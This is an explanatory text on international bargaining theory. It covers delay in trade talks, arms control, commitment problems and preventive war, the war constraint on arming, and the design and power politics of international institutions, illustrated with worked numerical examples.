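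Delay can occur even without private information. In *Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents*, Fernandez and Glazer modelled a union and a firm that exchange wage offers while the union decides in each period whether to strike. Some equilibria include several periods of strikes before a settlement, although both sides are rational and fully informed. Fernandez and Glazer suggest that tariff wars may work the same way.

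Fearon also has a practical reason for limiting his states to two deals. A government often has to win over ministries and interest groups before it can change its offer, so a new compromise may be hard to produce. He adds that, in statistical studies of labour strikes, war-of-attrition models tend to fit better than models with a steady stream of offers. These points show that a long standoff is possible even when states could compromise, but not that patient states will always get stuck, and Fearon predicts standoffs only in some cases.

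### The trade rounds

Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, governments negotiated tariff cuts in rounds that lasted years. Fearon finds that the last three rounds before his article stalled over who would make the final concessions. Monitoring and the fear of cheating were lesser problems.

In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, the key concessions came in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. John W. Evans, whose history of the round Fearon cites, explains why both sides waited. The Americans wanted to be sure they could get nothing more from the European Economic Community. The Europeans had reason to think that Washington could not accept a failure and would concede more to avoid one. Evans thinks that hope must have faded when the administration did not ask Congress for more time.

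Deadlines worked less well in the Uruguay Round, where the United States and the European Community fought over farm subsidies. The talks on agriculture broke down in Brussels in December 1990, just before the American authority expired. Congress extended it to June 1993, but that date also passed without an agreement. Fearon notes that the 1990 deadline may have been less credible because the law already provided for a two-year extension.

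These cases show governments holding out against each other, as in a war of attrition, but they are weaker evidence that a long shadow of the future was the reason. Negotiators may also wait because they expect their position to improve. In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz built a model in which bargaining power shifts only with major events such as elections, and players can be too optimistic about the next shift. Their model also produces delays and deadline effects, so a burst of last-minute concessions fits either explanation.

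### Dulles and the arms race

In the 1950s, the superpowers neither looked for ways to verify an agreement to slow the arms race nor made one. Cooperation theorists would expect them to do both, because for most of the Cold War each superpower expected to deal with the other for a long time and would have saved money by slowing the race.

Monitoring was part of the reason. The Soviet government refused to allow inspections on its territory, and the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms agreements were unenforceable without them. Moscow refused because it did not trust inspectors not to spy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, compared them to a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese, telling the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese."

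But Fearon thinks monitoring was not the main obstacle. In June 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He added that America's greater military potential gave it bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Dulles knew the arms race was expensive, but he wanted to continue it because he expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

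The political scientist Matthew Evangelista read the same period differently, concluding that most American officials preferred an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get, which makes the situation a Deadlock. The two readings are hard to tell apart, because a state holding out for better terms also rejects every current offer. The memo is good evidence that Dulles thought in terms of outlasting his opponent, but weaker evidence that both governments would have preferred some agreement to the race, which Fearon's interpretation requires.

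His account of the 1960s is more secure. The two governments had negotiated for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. In 1963 they settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests. Neither had to admit inspectors, because each could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere and could then do the same.

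Atmospheric tests could be monitored from a distance, and satellites later made it possible to monitor missiles too. Once each side could photograph the other's launchers from above, the two could bargain seriously over what became the SALT I agreements of 1972. Some American senators and generals still had doubts about verification, but the hard questions were now about terms: how many anti-missile systems each side could have and where, which missiles would count, and what the relative limits should be.

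### How long will the agreement last?

Governments' discount rates are hard to measure, so Fearon does not compare patient states with impatient ones. He uses a rough substitute, which is how long the parties expect an agreement to last. Border settlements are meant to be permanent, and some border disputes last for decades. Russia and Japan have forgone trade and investment because of their dispute over the Kuril Islands. Civil wars are also often long, and they end in constitutions that people expect to live under indefinitely. By contrast, governments quickly agree on joint statements about a hostage crisis or on a brief intervention in currency markets.

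The pattern fits, but border disputes and currency interventions differ in more than their time horizon. Territory can matter to voters in ways that an exchange rate doesn't. Warring factions also have good reason to fear that whoever takes power will ignore the constitution, and Fearon agrees that this fear is crucial.

Fearon concludes that the longer governments expect a set of rules to bind them, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its content, which makes strong international institutions harder to build. Two things can offset this. In talks among many states, the others can go ahead without a state that holds out, and the risk of being left out pushes it to settle, much as impatience would. France and Germany used this risk against Britain in the 1980s, when they threatened to form their own free trade area during the negotiations over the Single European Act. An existing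 institution can also help by providing precedents that serve as focal points and by making failure more embarrassing. When GATT rounds stalled, the business press regularly warned that the whole trading system might collapse.

### Talks that never start

Many studies of negotiations find little fear of cheating. The political scientists Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne, for instance, saw few signs that it hampered the economic bargaining at the Bonn summit of 1978. Fearon warns against taking such findings as support for his emphasis on bargaining over terms, because they reflect a selection effect. Governments that expect any agreement to fall apart won't spend years negotiating one. They may instead talk about how to improve monitoring, sign something vague or not meet at all. Scholars who study serious negotiations are therefore looking at cases in which enforcement was already manageable,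 which makes the fear of cheating look less important than it is.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom had made a related argument in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They were answering the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states generally keep their agreements and that enforcement has little to do with it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states choose how deep their cooperation goes, meaning how much an agreement changes what they would have done without it. If states go only as deep as they can enforce, they will have a good record of compliance even when the fear of cheating has kept them from most of the possible gains.

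The enforceability condition shows how this could happen. If the costs stay at 5 and *r* at 0.1, an even split lasts under a one-year detection lag as long as cheating brings no more than about 53 a year. Under a three-year lag, the limit is about 16. If deeper agreements are more tempting to break, states that are slow to detect violations would sign only shallow ones, which offer little gain from cheating, and would keep them. An observer who saw only the signed treaties would find perfect compliance under both lags.

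Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains much about the superpowers. Downs and his co-authors point out that American and Soviet arms agreements did not change either side's weapons programmes much. Fearon answers that if weak enforcement had deprived both governments of large gains, their leaders should have been unhappy about it and looking for ways to improve enforcement. Downs and his co-authors do not show that they were. In the 1950s Dulles supported the Open Skies proposal for mutual aerial inspection mainly to deflect public pressure for arms control, not as a step towards deeper agreements.

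This test is reasonable but demanding, because leaders may not complain about the loss of an agreement they never thought possible. Fearon's better suggestion is to study a whole issue over time, including the years without negotiations, and ask what stopped governments from talking. Some scholars had blamed failed talks on states' fear that a partner who gained more would later use the advantage against them, but Fearon counts that as a commitment problem rather than a bargaining problem.

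### Tests on larger samples

Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff tested Fearon's prediction directly in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014). They took a random sample of international agreements on different issues and compared how long each had taken to negotiate. Agreements without an expiry date had taken twice as long as those that had one or were short-term for some other reason. They suggest that a government that wants a quick result can accept an agreement that expires.

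Negotiators choose the expiry date, which makes its effect on speed hard to measure. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), which also used a random sample of agreements, found that states limit the duration of agreements more often when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk. If uncertain subjects also take longer to negotiate, the true effect of an expiry date could be larger than the sample suggests. But governments may choose a short agreement because they are in a hurry, and the expiry date would then appear to cause speed that it did not.

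Lechner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Seal the Deal?*, studied 198 negotiations over preferential trade agreements since 1990. Half took less than about 645 days. India and Sri Lanka took 26 days, while Australia and South Korea took 5,072, or nearly fourteen years. Lechner and Wüthrich dealt at least partly with the selection effect by first estimating which countries start negotiating and then, allowing for that, how long the negotiations take.

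They expected talks to last longer between countries whose earlier trade agreements differed more. Such countries were less likely to start negotiating, but once they did, the difference had no clear effect on how long the talks took. The length of talks is therefore an incomplete measure of how much an obstacle matters.

Fearon argues that governments bargained hard in GATT because they expected to be bound by the outcome, so stronger enforcement should go with longer talks. Lechner and Wüthrich scored the strength of each agreement's dispute settlement and found no significant relation to the length of talks. They did find a relation for escape clauses, which let a country suspend some of its obligations. They estimate that each additional point for these clauses, on a scale from 0 to 5, went with talks about 11 per cent shorter. Each additional point for the conditions on using them, on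 a scale from 0 to 6, went with talks about 19 per cent longer.

The result on escape clauses can be read as evidence for or against Fearon. If such clauses keep an agreement in force through hard times, they lengthen the shadow of the future and should slow the talks. If they make each concession less binding, the parties have less to fight over and the talks should go faster. The data favour the second reading, and Lechner and Wüthrich conclude that flexibility helps to prevent a war of attrition. But they measure the time from the start of talks to signature, which leaves out the worst standoffs, where no agreement was ever reached.

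More democratic groups of countries also reached modest agreements faster. Lechner and Wüthrich predict 789 days for a fairly democratic group and 985 for a less democratic one. They think elections act as deadlines, because a leader who may soon lose office wants a result to show voters. That fits Fearon's claim that a short horizon speeds up bargaining. The advantage disappears once an agreement requires new commitments on about 19 per cent of the provisions Lechner and Wüthrich track, perhaps because leaders fear how voters will react to ambitious terms.

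Impatience may affect who gets the better deal as well as how quickly the parties reach one. *Rewarding Impatience* (Blaydes 2004) uses a simpler version of Fearon's model to study OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, whose members negotiate production quotas and are then tempted to pump more. It finds that impatience can be a source of bargaining strength. The enforceability condition suggests why. Suppose cheating brings a gain of 20 a year, going without a deal brings a loss of 5, and detection takes two years. If Ben's discount rate is 0.05, he will keep any deal. If Ann is more impatient, with a rate of 0.12, she will keep only deals that give her at least a third of the benefits, and at 0.13 she needs about 72 per cent. Ben has to offer her that much or have no agreement. Her impatience helps her only up to a point, because at 0.14 even the whole benefit would not stop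 her from cheating.

The evidence from OPEC is shaky. Goodrich (2006), in *A Comment on 'Rewarding Impatience'*, reported computer-related errors in Blaydes's analysis, corrected them, and re-estimated her models with controls for fixed differences between countries. Blaydes published a reply in the same issue of the journal. Colgan (2013), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, raised a more basic doubt when he found in four tests that OPEC has little or no effect on how much oil its members produce. If he is right, the quotas are not enforceable agreements, and by Fearon's reasoning the members would have little reason to bargain hard over them.

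## Why do shifting power and the risk of war limit what rivals can agree to?

In Fearon's model of hard bargaining, states that fail to agree go without a deal. Armed rivals can also fight for what they want, and a deal between them may change who would win. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states ever fight costly wars when they could agree in advance on what the war would decide.

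### The bargaining range

Suppose Ann and Ben are two states that dispute a territory. If they divide it peacefully, Ann gets a share *x* and Ben gets 1 − *x*. If they fight, Ann wins with probability *p* and the winner takes everything. War costs Ann cA and Ben cB, measured in the same units as the territory.

On average, war gives Ann *p* − cA, so she prefers any larger share to fighting. It gives Ben 1 − *p* − cB, so he prefers peace as long as Ann's share is below *p* + cB. Both prefer peace when her share is between *p* − cA and *p* + cB. If Ann would win three times in ten and each side's cost is 0.1, both prefer any share for her between 0.2 and 0.4 to fighting. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so it exists whenever war costs something.

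The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, and that the states do not enjoy gambling and can divide the territory finely. Fearon considers these assumptions mild. They are enough to rule out a Deadlock over war, in which no settlement would leave both sides better off than fighting. A leader may correctly expect to profit from a war, but that doesn't explain why the war happens, because some settlement would have brought both sides more.

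Fearon finds three coherent reasons why rational states might still fail to reach such a settlement. They may have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or they may be unable to divide what they dispute.

### Bluffing about strength

If Ann and Ben are each certain of winning, each expects 0.9 from war and no division can satisfy both. Two rational states can disagree this much about who would win only if they know different things. They could then share what they know, but Fearon argues that each has a reason to exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight.

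A model in his appendix shows how this leads to war. Suppose Ann's chance of winning is 0.3 and her cost is 0.1. She knows only that Ben's cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. She makes a single demand, which he either accepts or answers with war. He accepts 0.3 whatever his cost. If she demands 0.35, he fights when his cost is below 0.05, which has a probability of 25 per cent. The higher demand is worth 0.75 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.3125 to her, and no other demand is worth more, so she accepts a one-in-four risk of war to get better terms.

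Ben could tell Ann his cost before she makes her demand, but a bluffer could make the same claim, as in the war of attrition. Fearon proves that such talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as Ann does not choose her demand at random.

Japan had this difficulty before its war with Russia in 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan's leaders could not correct this opinion just by saying their forces were good, and revealing how they planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

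Fearon is less sure that hidden military strength often causes war. If it did, leaders who see a rival stand firm should sometimes lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. He knows of no clear case of this, although leaders often revise their view of a rival's willingness to fight. He allows that disagreements about relative power may come more often from limits on leaders' reasoning than from private information.

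### Stakes that cannot be divided

The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The throne could not be divided, and nobody seems to have proposed that two princes take turns. But states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to a deal, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. They can also draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to share out construction contracts without a war. Fearon therefore thinks that when a stake seems indivisible, the cause usually lies in domestic politics.

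Powell (2006) argues that the problem with indivisible stakes is really one of commitment. A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides, but one of them will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself now. Ann and Ben could avoid a destructive war by tossing a coin for the throne, but the loser could still choose to fight.

### A rival that is getting stronger

A commitment problem can also lead to war when one side is gaining power. Suppose Ann's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and rises to p₂ from the next period on. In each period she demands a share of the territory, and Ben accepts or fights. A war costs him cB once and permanently settles who holds the territory. As in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a payoff one period later is worth δ times as much.

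If Ben attacks now, he can expect

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − cB.

If he waits, Ann will demand as much as he will bear once she is stronger. That is x₂ = p₂ + (1 − δ)cB, which makes him indifferent between accepting and fighting. The most she can offer him now is the whole territory for one period. So by waiting he gets at most

1 + δ(1 − x₂)/(1 − δ).

Attacking is better for him if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to Fearon's condition:

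δp₂ − p₁ > (1 − δ)²cB.

If δ is 0.9, p₁ is 0.3 and cB is 0.1, the right side is 0.001. The left side is 0.33 if Ann's chance rises to 0.7 and 0.15 if it rises to 0.5. Ben attacks in both cases, and he would attack even if her chance rose only to 0.34.

War comes this easily because Ben pays for it once while the territory brings an income forever, and because Ann later keeps everything that peace saves. Both assumptions can be relaxed. Suppose each side bears its cost of war in every period, and Ann later takes only p₂ − cA, the least she would accept rather than fight. The condition for war is then

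δp₂ − p₁ > cB + δcA.

With both costs at 0.1, the right side is 0.19. A rise to 0.7 still brings war, but a rise to 0.5 does not. Ben's payoffs show the difference:

| | Ben attacks now | Ben waits, Ann's chance rises to 0.5 | Ben waits, Ann's chance rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One-off cost, Ann keeps the savings** | 6.9 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| **Recurring cost, Ben gets the savings** | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 |

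The milder condition fits a general result in Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). Bargaining must be wasteful, even with full information, if the payoff that one side can guarantee itself shifts within a single period by more than the two sides save by agreeing.

Whether Ben attacks therefore depends on how quickly Ann's chance of winning rises. If it rose from 0.3 to 0.7 in twenty steps of 0.02, Ben would not attack even under the stricter assumptions. Ann could begin by demanding only 0.13 of the territory, well below what her present strength would bring, and raise her demand as she grew stronger. If her chance rose in a single jump, she would have only one period in which to compensate him, and even giving him the whole territory for that period would not be enough.

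Patience supports cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where power is stable, but it gives a declining state more reason to attack. If δ were 0.5, a rise to 0.5 would not bring war under either set of assumptions, because Ben would care less about his later losses.

Ben attacks because he expects to have to accept worse terms in peace later, not because he expects Ann to attack him. Fearon sees this fear in Germany and Austria-Hungary before 1914. Russia was growing stronger, and it could have promised not to press its interests in the Balkans so hard that it endangered Austria-Hungary. But a stronger Russia could have demanded more there, and Austria-Hungary would have had to give way. Such a promise was so clearly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

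Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914, but probably did not cause the First World War by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so the war was not a simple case of preventive war.

A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. In the classical European balance of power, governments expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain some too. Unlike a promise of restraint, a transfer of territory doesn't depend on the stronger state's later good behaviour.

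### Striking first

The advantage of attacking first can create a similar problem even if neither state is growing stronger. Suppose Ann would win with probability 0.65 if she attacked and 0.35 if Ben did, and war again costs each of them 0.1. Ann then needs a share of at least 0.55 to make peace as good as attacking. Ben needs the same, but they cannot both have more than half. In general, no peaceful division is stable if attacking first, rather than defending, raises Ann's chance of winning by more than the combined costs of war, cA + cB.

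Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because whoever is shot dead cannot retaliate in the next round.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone have caused many wars. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, they did not conclude that one side would attack whatever diplomacy achieved. They had all lived in peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks it is more likely that first-strike advantages narrow the range of workable settlements, which makes other obstacles to agreement more dangerous.

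### What anarchy leaves unexplained

None of these wars could happen in the same way if a government above the states enforced their agreements. But the absence of such a government, called anarchy, also exists in peacetime, and Fearon accepts that a constant condition cannot explain why one bargain fails and another succeeds. In his view, a theory has to show how anarchy prevents a particular bargain and which circumstances make this more likely.

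Powell goes further and traces preventive wars, first strikes and conflicts over strategic territory all to large, rapid shifts in power. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his reasoning about first strikes, a state that holds back gives its opponent the advantage of attacking, which has the same effect as a sudden loss of power.

In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), Powell had already questioned how much anarchy explains. The states in his model never have a government above them, but whether they can cooperate depends on how much they would lose by fighting. Cooperation breaks down when those losses are low enough to make war a real option, and becomes possible again when they are too high for that.

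Leventoğlu and Slantchev object that the theory of power shifts does not explain how fighting removes the commitment problem that started the war. Fearon's model removes the problem by assuming that the winner imposes its terms forever. Real wars often end with both states surviving and their relative power still able to change.

### Relative gains

In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco raised another realist objection to the cooperation theory of the 1980s. He argued that states care about relative gains, so a state may refuse a deal that benefits it if its partner would benefit more. Models of shifting power can explain the same refusal without assuming, as a literal reading of Grieco does, that states value being ahead for its own sake.

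States often bargain over things that affect their future bargaining power. In Fearon's account, a state that concedes territory may make its rival stronger and so able to demand still more. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more. The two countries then fought a war that both wanted to avoid.

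An unequal gain from trade or technology can have the same effect as an island. Suppose a joint project would give Ann and Ben an extra 0.05 each per period but also raise Ann's chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.6. She could then demand another 0.1 of the disputed territory in every period. Ben would gain 0.05 from the project and lose 0.1 in later bargaining. He refuses because his own payoff would fall, not because he envies Ann.

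Ann could promise to leave the territory as it is, or to pay Ben 0.1 in every period. Either promise, if kept, would leave both of them 0.05 better off. But once Ann is stronger, she would have no reason to keep it, and Ben could not make her. Fearon therefore treats relative gains as a commitment problem rather than a bargaining problem, in which the parties disagree about how to share the benefits. Ann and Ben could agree on how to share them, but the agreement would not last.

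Unequal gains should therefore matter less when a partner cannot easily turn them into power, or when power shifts slowly. Ben would have little reason to refuse if Ann spent her profits on consumption and her chance of winning stayed at 0.5.

### The war constraint

The model so far takes Ann and Ben's chances of winning a war as given. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018), states choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms help them deter attacks and take territory, and also affect how they settle other disputes in peacetime.

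Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, use a simplified form of these payoffs that allows a worked example. Ann and Ben each have resources of 1 per period and cannot consume what they spend on arms. They dispute issues worth 0.2 per period, and δ is 0.9.

We can first leave war aside and suppose that each state's share of the issues equals its share of the two states' total arms. If each considers only its own interest in the current period, it spends 5 per cent of its resources on arms. Each then gets half of the issues, as it would if both spent the same smaller amount. Both can therefore gain by agreeing to cut their arms, and they can enforce the agreement by threatening to return to 5 per cent.

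But a state with fewer arms is easier to conquer. Suppose now that a state's chance of winning a war also equals its share of total arms. The loser gets nothing from then on, while the winner takes the issues and the loser's territory and no longer needs to arm. After the costs of war, let victory be worth 10.8 in total. If both states spend *a* on arms, lasting peace is worth

(1 − a + 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 11 − 10a

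to each. A state that suddenly raises its spending to *b* and attacks can expect

1 − b + 10.8b/(a + b).

Peace lasts only if no value of *b* makes attacking worth more than peace. The lowest level of arms that meets this condition is about 2.9 per cent of each state's resources. If both spent 2 per cent, either could gain by suddenly building up its arms and attacking. Ann and Ben can therefore agree to cut their arms from 5 per cent to 2.9 per cent but no further, even though both would be richer with none. Fearon calls this limit the "war constraint".

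Deterrence takes a lot of resources partly because each side's arming increases the other's need to arm. When Ben arms, he reduces Ann's chance of conquering him, but he also has less to consume in peacetime. Peace becomes less valuable to him and an attack more tempting, so Ann needs more arms to deter him. Her spending then makes peace less valuable to her. If victory is worth 11 instead of 10.8, the arms needed to keep the peace rise from 2.9 to 9.1 per cent of resources. If arms did not reduce peacetime consumption, 2.4 per cent would be enough. If victory is worth more than 11, no level of arms prevents war.

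Ann and Ben each know exactly what the other wants, so reassurance would not help them. In the usual security dilemma, by contrast, states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions, even though each wants only to keep what it has. In a correction to his article, Fearon (2018) says that when one state values territory more, the other tends to arm more.

Faster detection would allow deeper arms cuts. In the example with victory worth 10.8, the attacker's best build-up raises its arms spending from 2.9 to about 53 per cent of its resources in one period. If inspectors could reliably expose a build-up before it passed 10 per cent, with time left to respond, Ann and Ben could cut their arms spending to about 0.8 per cent. To cut this far, they would first have to change the rules about what each can see.

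The example also assumes that states buy new arms in every period, whereas real weapons last for years. *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper (Fearon 2011), lets arms accumulate. Two equal states can then build up until a one-period "break out" no longer gives enough of an advantage to be worthwhile, and stay at that level.

### When attack has the advantage

Offensive advantage tightens the war constraint. Suppose an attacker's arms count for 1.2 times as much as a defender's, and victory is again worth 10.8. Ann and Ben must now spend 5 per cent of their resources to keep the peace, so they can no longer save anything by agreeing to limit their arms. If an attacker's arms count for more than 1.25 times as much, no level of arms will deter an attack.

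Bressler and colleagues extend the analysis beyond that point by adding outcomes in which the states fight, whereas Fearon had concentrated on when peace can last and how good it is. They find that states' welfare follows a U shape as the advantage shifts from defence to attack. Welfare is highest when defence has a strong advantage, because attacks rarely succeed and a few arms are enough. It falls as attack becomes easier and deterrence more expensive. Once war is unavoidable, however, a further advantage for the attacker can make the states better off.

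Extra arms improve a state's odds most when attack and defence are evenly matched. When attackers have a large advantage, striking first matters more than having a somewhat larger army, so states put less of their wealth into war. Their wars are also more likely to end quickly. The winner then has no rival left to arm against and can spend less on arms, which Bressler and colleagues count as a benefit of the war. They point to Japan, where new weapons and military organisation made it possible to conquer and hold large areas, after which more than a century of fighting among warlords gave way to the peaceful Edo period.

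This is a narrow sense of "better off". The model averages the payoffs of two equal states before either knows which will win, and gives the loser a payoff of zero. It does not separately count deaths in the conquered state. Japan is also a favourable example, since the winners united the country and the peace lasted.

Bressler and colleagues urge caution, because governments have often overestimated how easy an attack would be. Austria-Hungary's invasion of Serbia in 1914, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 all turned into long wars of attrition. They add that states would do better to form a federation, which would also free them from arming against each other but without the losses of a war.

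## Who gets to write the rules, and who can lose by them?

If Ann and Ben let in each other's inspectors, they can cut their arms further than the war constraint would otherwise allow. Governments often attempt changes of this kind, as Axelrod and Keohane (1985) observed in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, the essay that closes Oye's volume. Leaders choose a strategy for the situation they face, but they also try to change that situation.

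One way to do this is to link issues. Ann and Ben can sustain cooperation in their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma only if δ is at least 0.5, so at 0.4 it fails. But they may have a second dispute with the same payoffs, except that cheating a cooperator brings 3.2 instead of 5. The threshold there is about 0.09, so they cooperate easily. If they answer a defection in either dispute by defecting in both, a cheat gains at most 2.2 in that round and loses 4 in every later round. The threshold for the two disputes together is about 0.35, so at a δ of 0.4 they can cooperate in both. But a false alarm in one dispute then ends cooperation in the other as well. Axelrod and Keohane point out that linked games can also be incompatible. A minister may be unable to keep a promise to a foreign government without breaking one to voters at home.

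Oye describes ways to improve the other conditions for cooperation. Governments can lengthen the shadow of the future by splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that nobody gains much by cheating at any one step. They can also reduce the number of players by making a deal with a few states instead of waiting for all, though Oye notes that this makes the gains smaller. The states left out may like such a deal much less than the states that make it.

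### What institutions do for their members

Keohane's case for institutions starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. If rights are clear, information is complete and bargaining costs nothing, people can bargain their way to an efficient outcome without a government. World politics meets none of these conditions, so Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that governments value regimes because regimes supply some of what is missing. For instance, regular reports on trade or arms help each government judge which others it can trust. Without them, an honest government is like someone selling a sound used car to buyers who can't tell it from a bad one.

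Regimes also make each further deal easier to arrange. Suppose a group of states could make twenty deals, each worth 2 to the group but costing 3 to arrange from scratch. None would be worth making. A standing forum with agreed procedures might cost 10 to set up and lower the cost of each deal to 1. The twenty deals would then bring a net gain of 20, or 10 after subtracting the cost of the forum. With only five deals to make, the forum would not be worth building, but if it already existed and cost little to run, it would be worth keeping. This is roughly why Keohane expected the postwar regimes to outlast American dominance.

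His evidence includes the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries founded in 1974. It achieved little in 1979, when the revolution in Iran set governments and companies scrambling for oil. In 1980, after Iraq invaded Iran, it did more to discourage panic buying, and the scramble was milder. But the importers also had larger stocks by then, so it is hard to say how much the agency contributed.

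If institutions exist because they are useful, their form should depend on the problem they have to solve. Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal developed this idea in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They assumed that states design institutions deliberately to further their own goals, and they offered sixteen conjectures about five features of design. Here is one for each feature:

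| Feature | What the designers decide | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Who may join | More restrictive when enforcement is harder |
| **Scope** | Which issues to cover | Broader when the parties disagree more about how to share the gains |
| **Centralisation** | Which tasks to give to a central body | More centralised when states are less sure what the others are doing |
| **Control** | How to make collective decisions | More unequal when contributions are more unequal |
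| **Flexibility** | How members can adjust or escape the rules | More flexible when future conditions are more uncertain |

The first conjecture is based on the idea that a club can punish cheats by expelling them, but only if it can keep its benefits from outsiders. The second is based on trades across issues. For example, a state that does badly on missile numbers may accept the result if the same treaty gives it what it wants on inspections.

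Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal published their framework alongside case studies, which supported many of its conjectures. But the case studies were written with the framework in mind, so Koremenos's later work on a random sample of agreements is a better test. She found that states limit the duration of agreements more often under uncertainty, which fits the conjecture about flexibility. In the same journal issue as the framework, Alexander Wendt objected that states may also pick a design because it seems legitimate to them, whether or not it is efficient.

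The conjecture about control shows how hard it can be to separate usefulness from power. In the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes roughly follow financial contributions. The United States has about a sixth of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs an 85 per cent majority. This veto may benefit every member, because the largest contributor might not put in so much money without it, and the fund would then be smaller. But we would expect the same voting rule if the richest member had simply bought a veto.

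### Choosing a point on the frontier

Keohane was mainly concerned with gains that states miss. States stuck in mutual defection are inside the Pareto frontier, the set of possible outcomes at which no state can gain without another losing, and better information may help them reach it. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that states often fight instead over which point on the frontier to choose. He found that this was the main disagreement in global communications, and that the states' relative power explained the choice.

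The couple choosing between opera and boxing have the same kind of disagreement. Krasner says a powerful player can settle it in three ways: by deciding who takes part, by deciding who moves first, or by changing the payoffs. Ann can move first by going to the opera early and leaving Ben to follow. She can change the payoffs if Ben depends on her for something else. Suppose she will withdraw 1.5 worth of it if he goes to the boxing. An evening at the boxing with her is then worth 1.5 to him instead of 3, so he too prefers the opera, which gives him 2. Only Ann wants this penalty, whereas both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma had a reason to vote for a fine on defection.

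Strong states needed weak ones more in some of Krasner's cases than in others. Some governments wanted foreign states to get their consent before photographing their territory by satellite. The United States had the satellites and could take the pictures without asking, and no regime formed. No regime formed for radio broadcasts across borders either. Radio frequencies were different, because even a weak state's transmitter can interfere with a strong state's signal. States created a regime for radio frequencies and international telecommunications, but its principles and rules changed as the distribution of power changed.

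Satellite frequencies and places in orbit were generally assigned first come, first served, which suited the countries that already had satellites. Developing countries feared arriving late in a crowded orbit, so they sought shares reserved for them in advance and won these as an exception. Up to the early 1980s, however, the existing procedure had not shut out any country that wanted to run its own communications satellites.

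The early history of satellite communications also shows how a state can control who takes part. In 1964 the United States and its partners founded INTELSAT, a single global organisation for communications satellites, and an American company initially held 61 per cent of it. France and West Germany later wanted an American rocket to launch their own satellites, called Symphonie. Washington agreed only on condition that the two countries did not run the satellites as a commercial service, which helped persuade the Europeans to build their own rocket. According to *INTELSAT*, a study of how the regime changed, technology and politics together shaped the regime, and a single agency could no longer accommodate the political interests involved once the technology's full potential became known.

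Krasner's argument isn't circular, because he doesn't infer power from who won. Satellites, rockets and large markets are visible before the bargaining starts. But all his evidence comes from one sector, communications. States that share a technical standard usually have little reason to cheat on it, whereas they have a much stronger temptation to cheat on arms control and trade agreements. So the communications cases are good evidence that power affects the terms, but they don't show that the enforcement problem is minor elsewhere.

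The political scientist Jack Knight made a similar argument about rules within societies. *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle of the sexes* (Farrell, 2024) applies it to women's historical struggle for recognition. Knight thinks power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists allow. One reason is that some people lose less than others when coordination fails. If Ann could get 1.9 from spending the evening with a friend, going to the boxing with Ben would gain her only 0.1, so she would risk almost nothing by holding out for the opera. When people with good alternatives repeatedly meet people with poor ones, everyone may come to expect the second group to give way.

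### Joining a pact that makes you worse off

Ben would rather have a different rule, but he is still better off at the opera than alone at the boxing. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that a state, by contrast, can join an institution voluntarily and end up worse off than if nobody had created it. He called the power to bring this about "go-it-alone power".

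Take three states, Ann, Ben and now Cara, who start with 5 each. Ann and Ben can make a pact that gives each of them 6 but lowers Cara's payoff to 2. Cara can then join on terms that give her 3 and raise theirs to 7:

| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No pact** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Pact without Cara** | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **Cara joins** | 7 | 7 | 3 |

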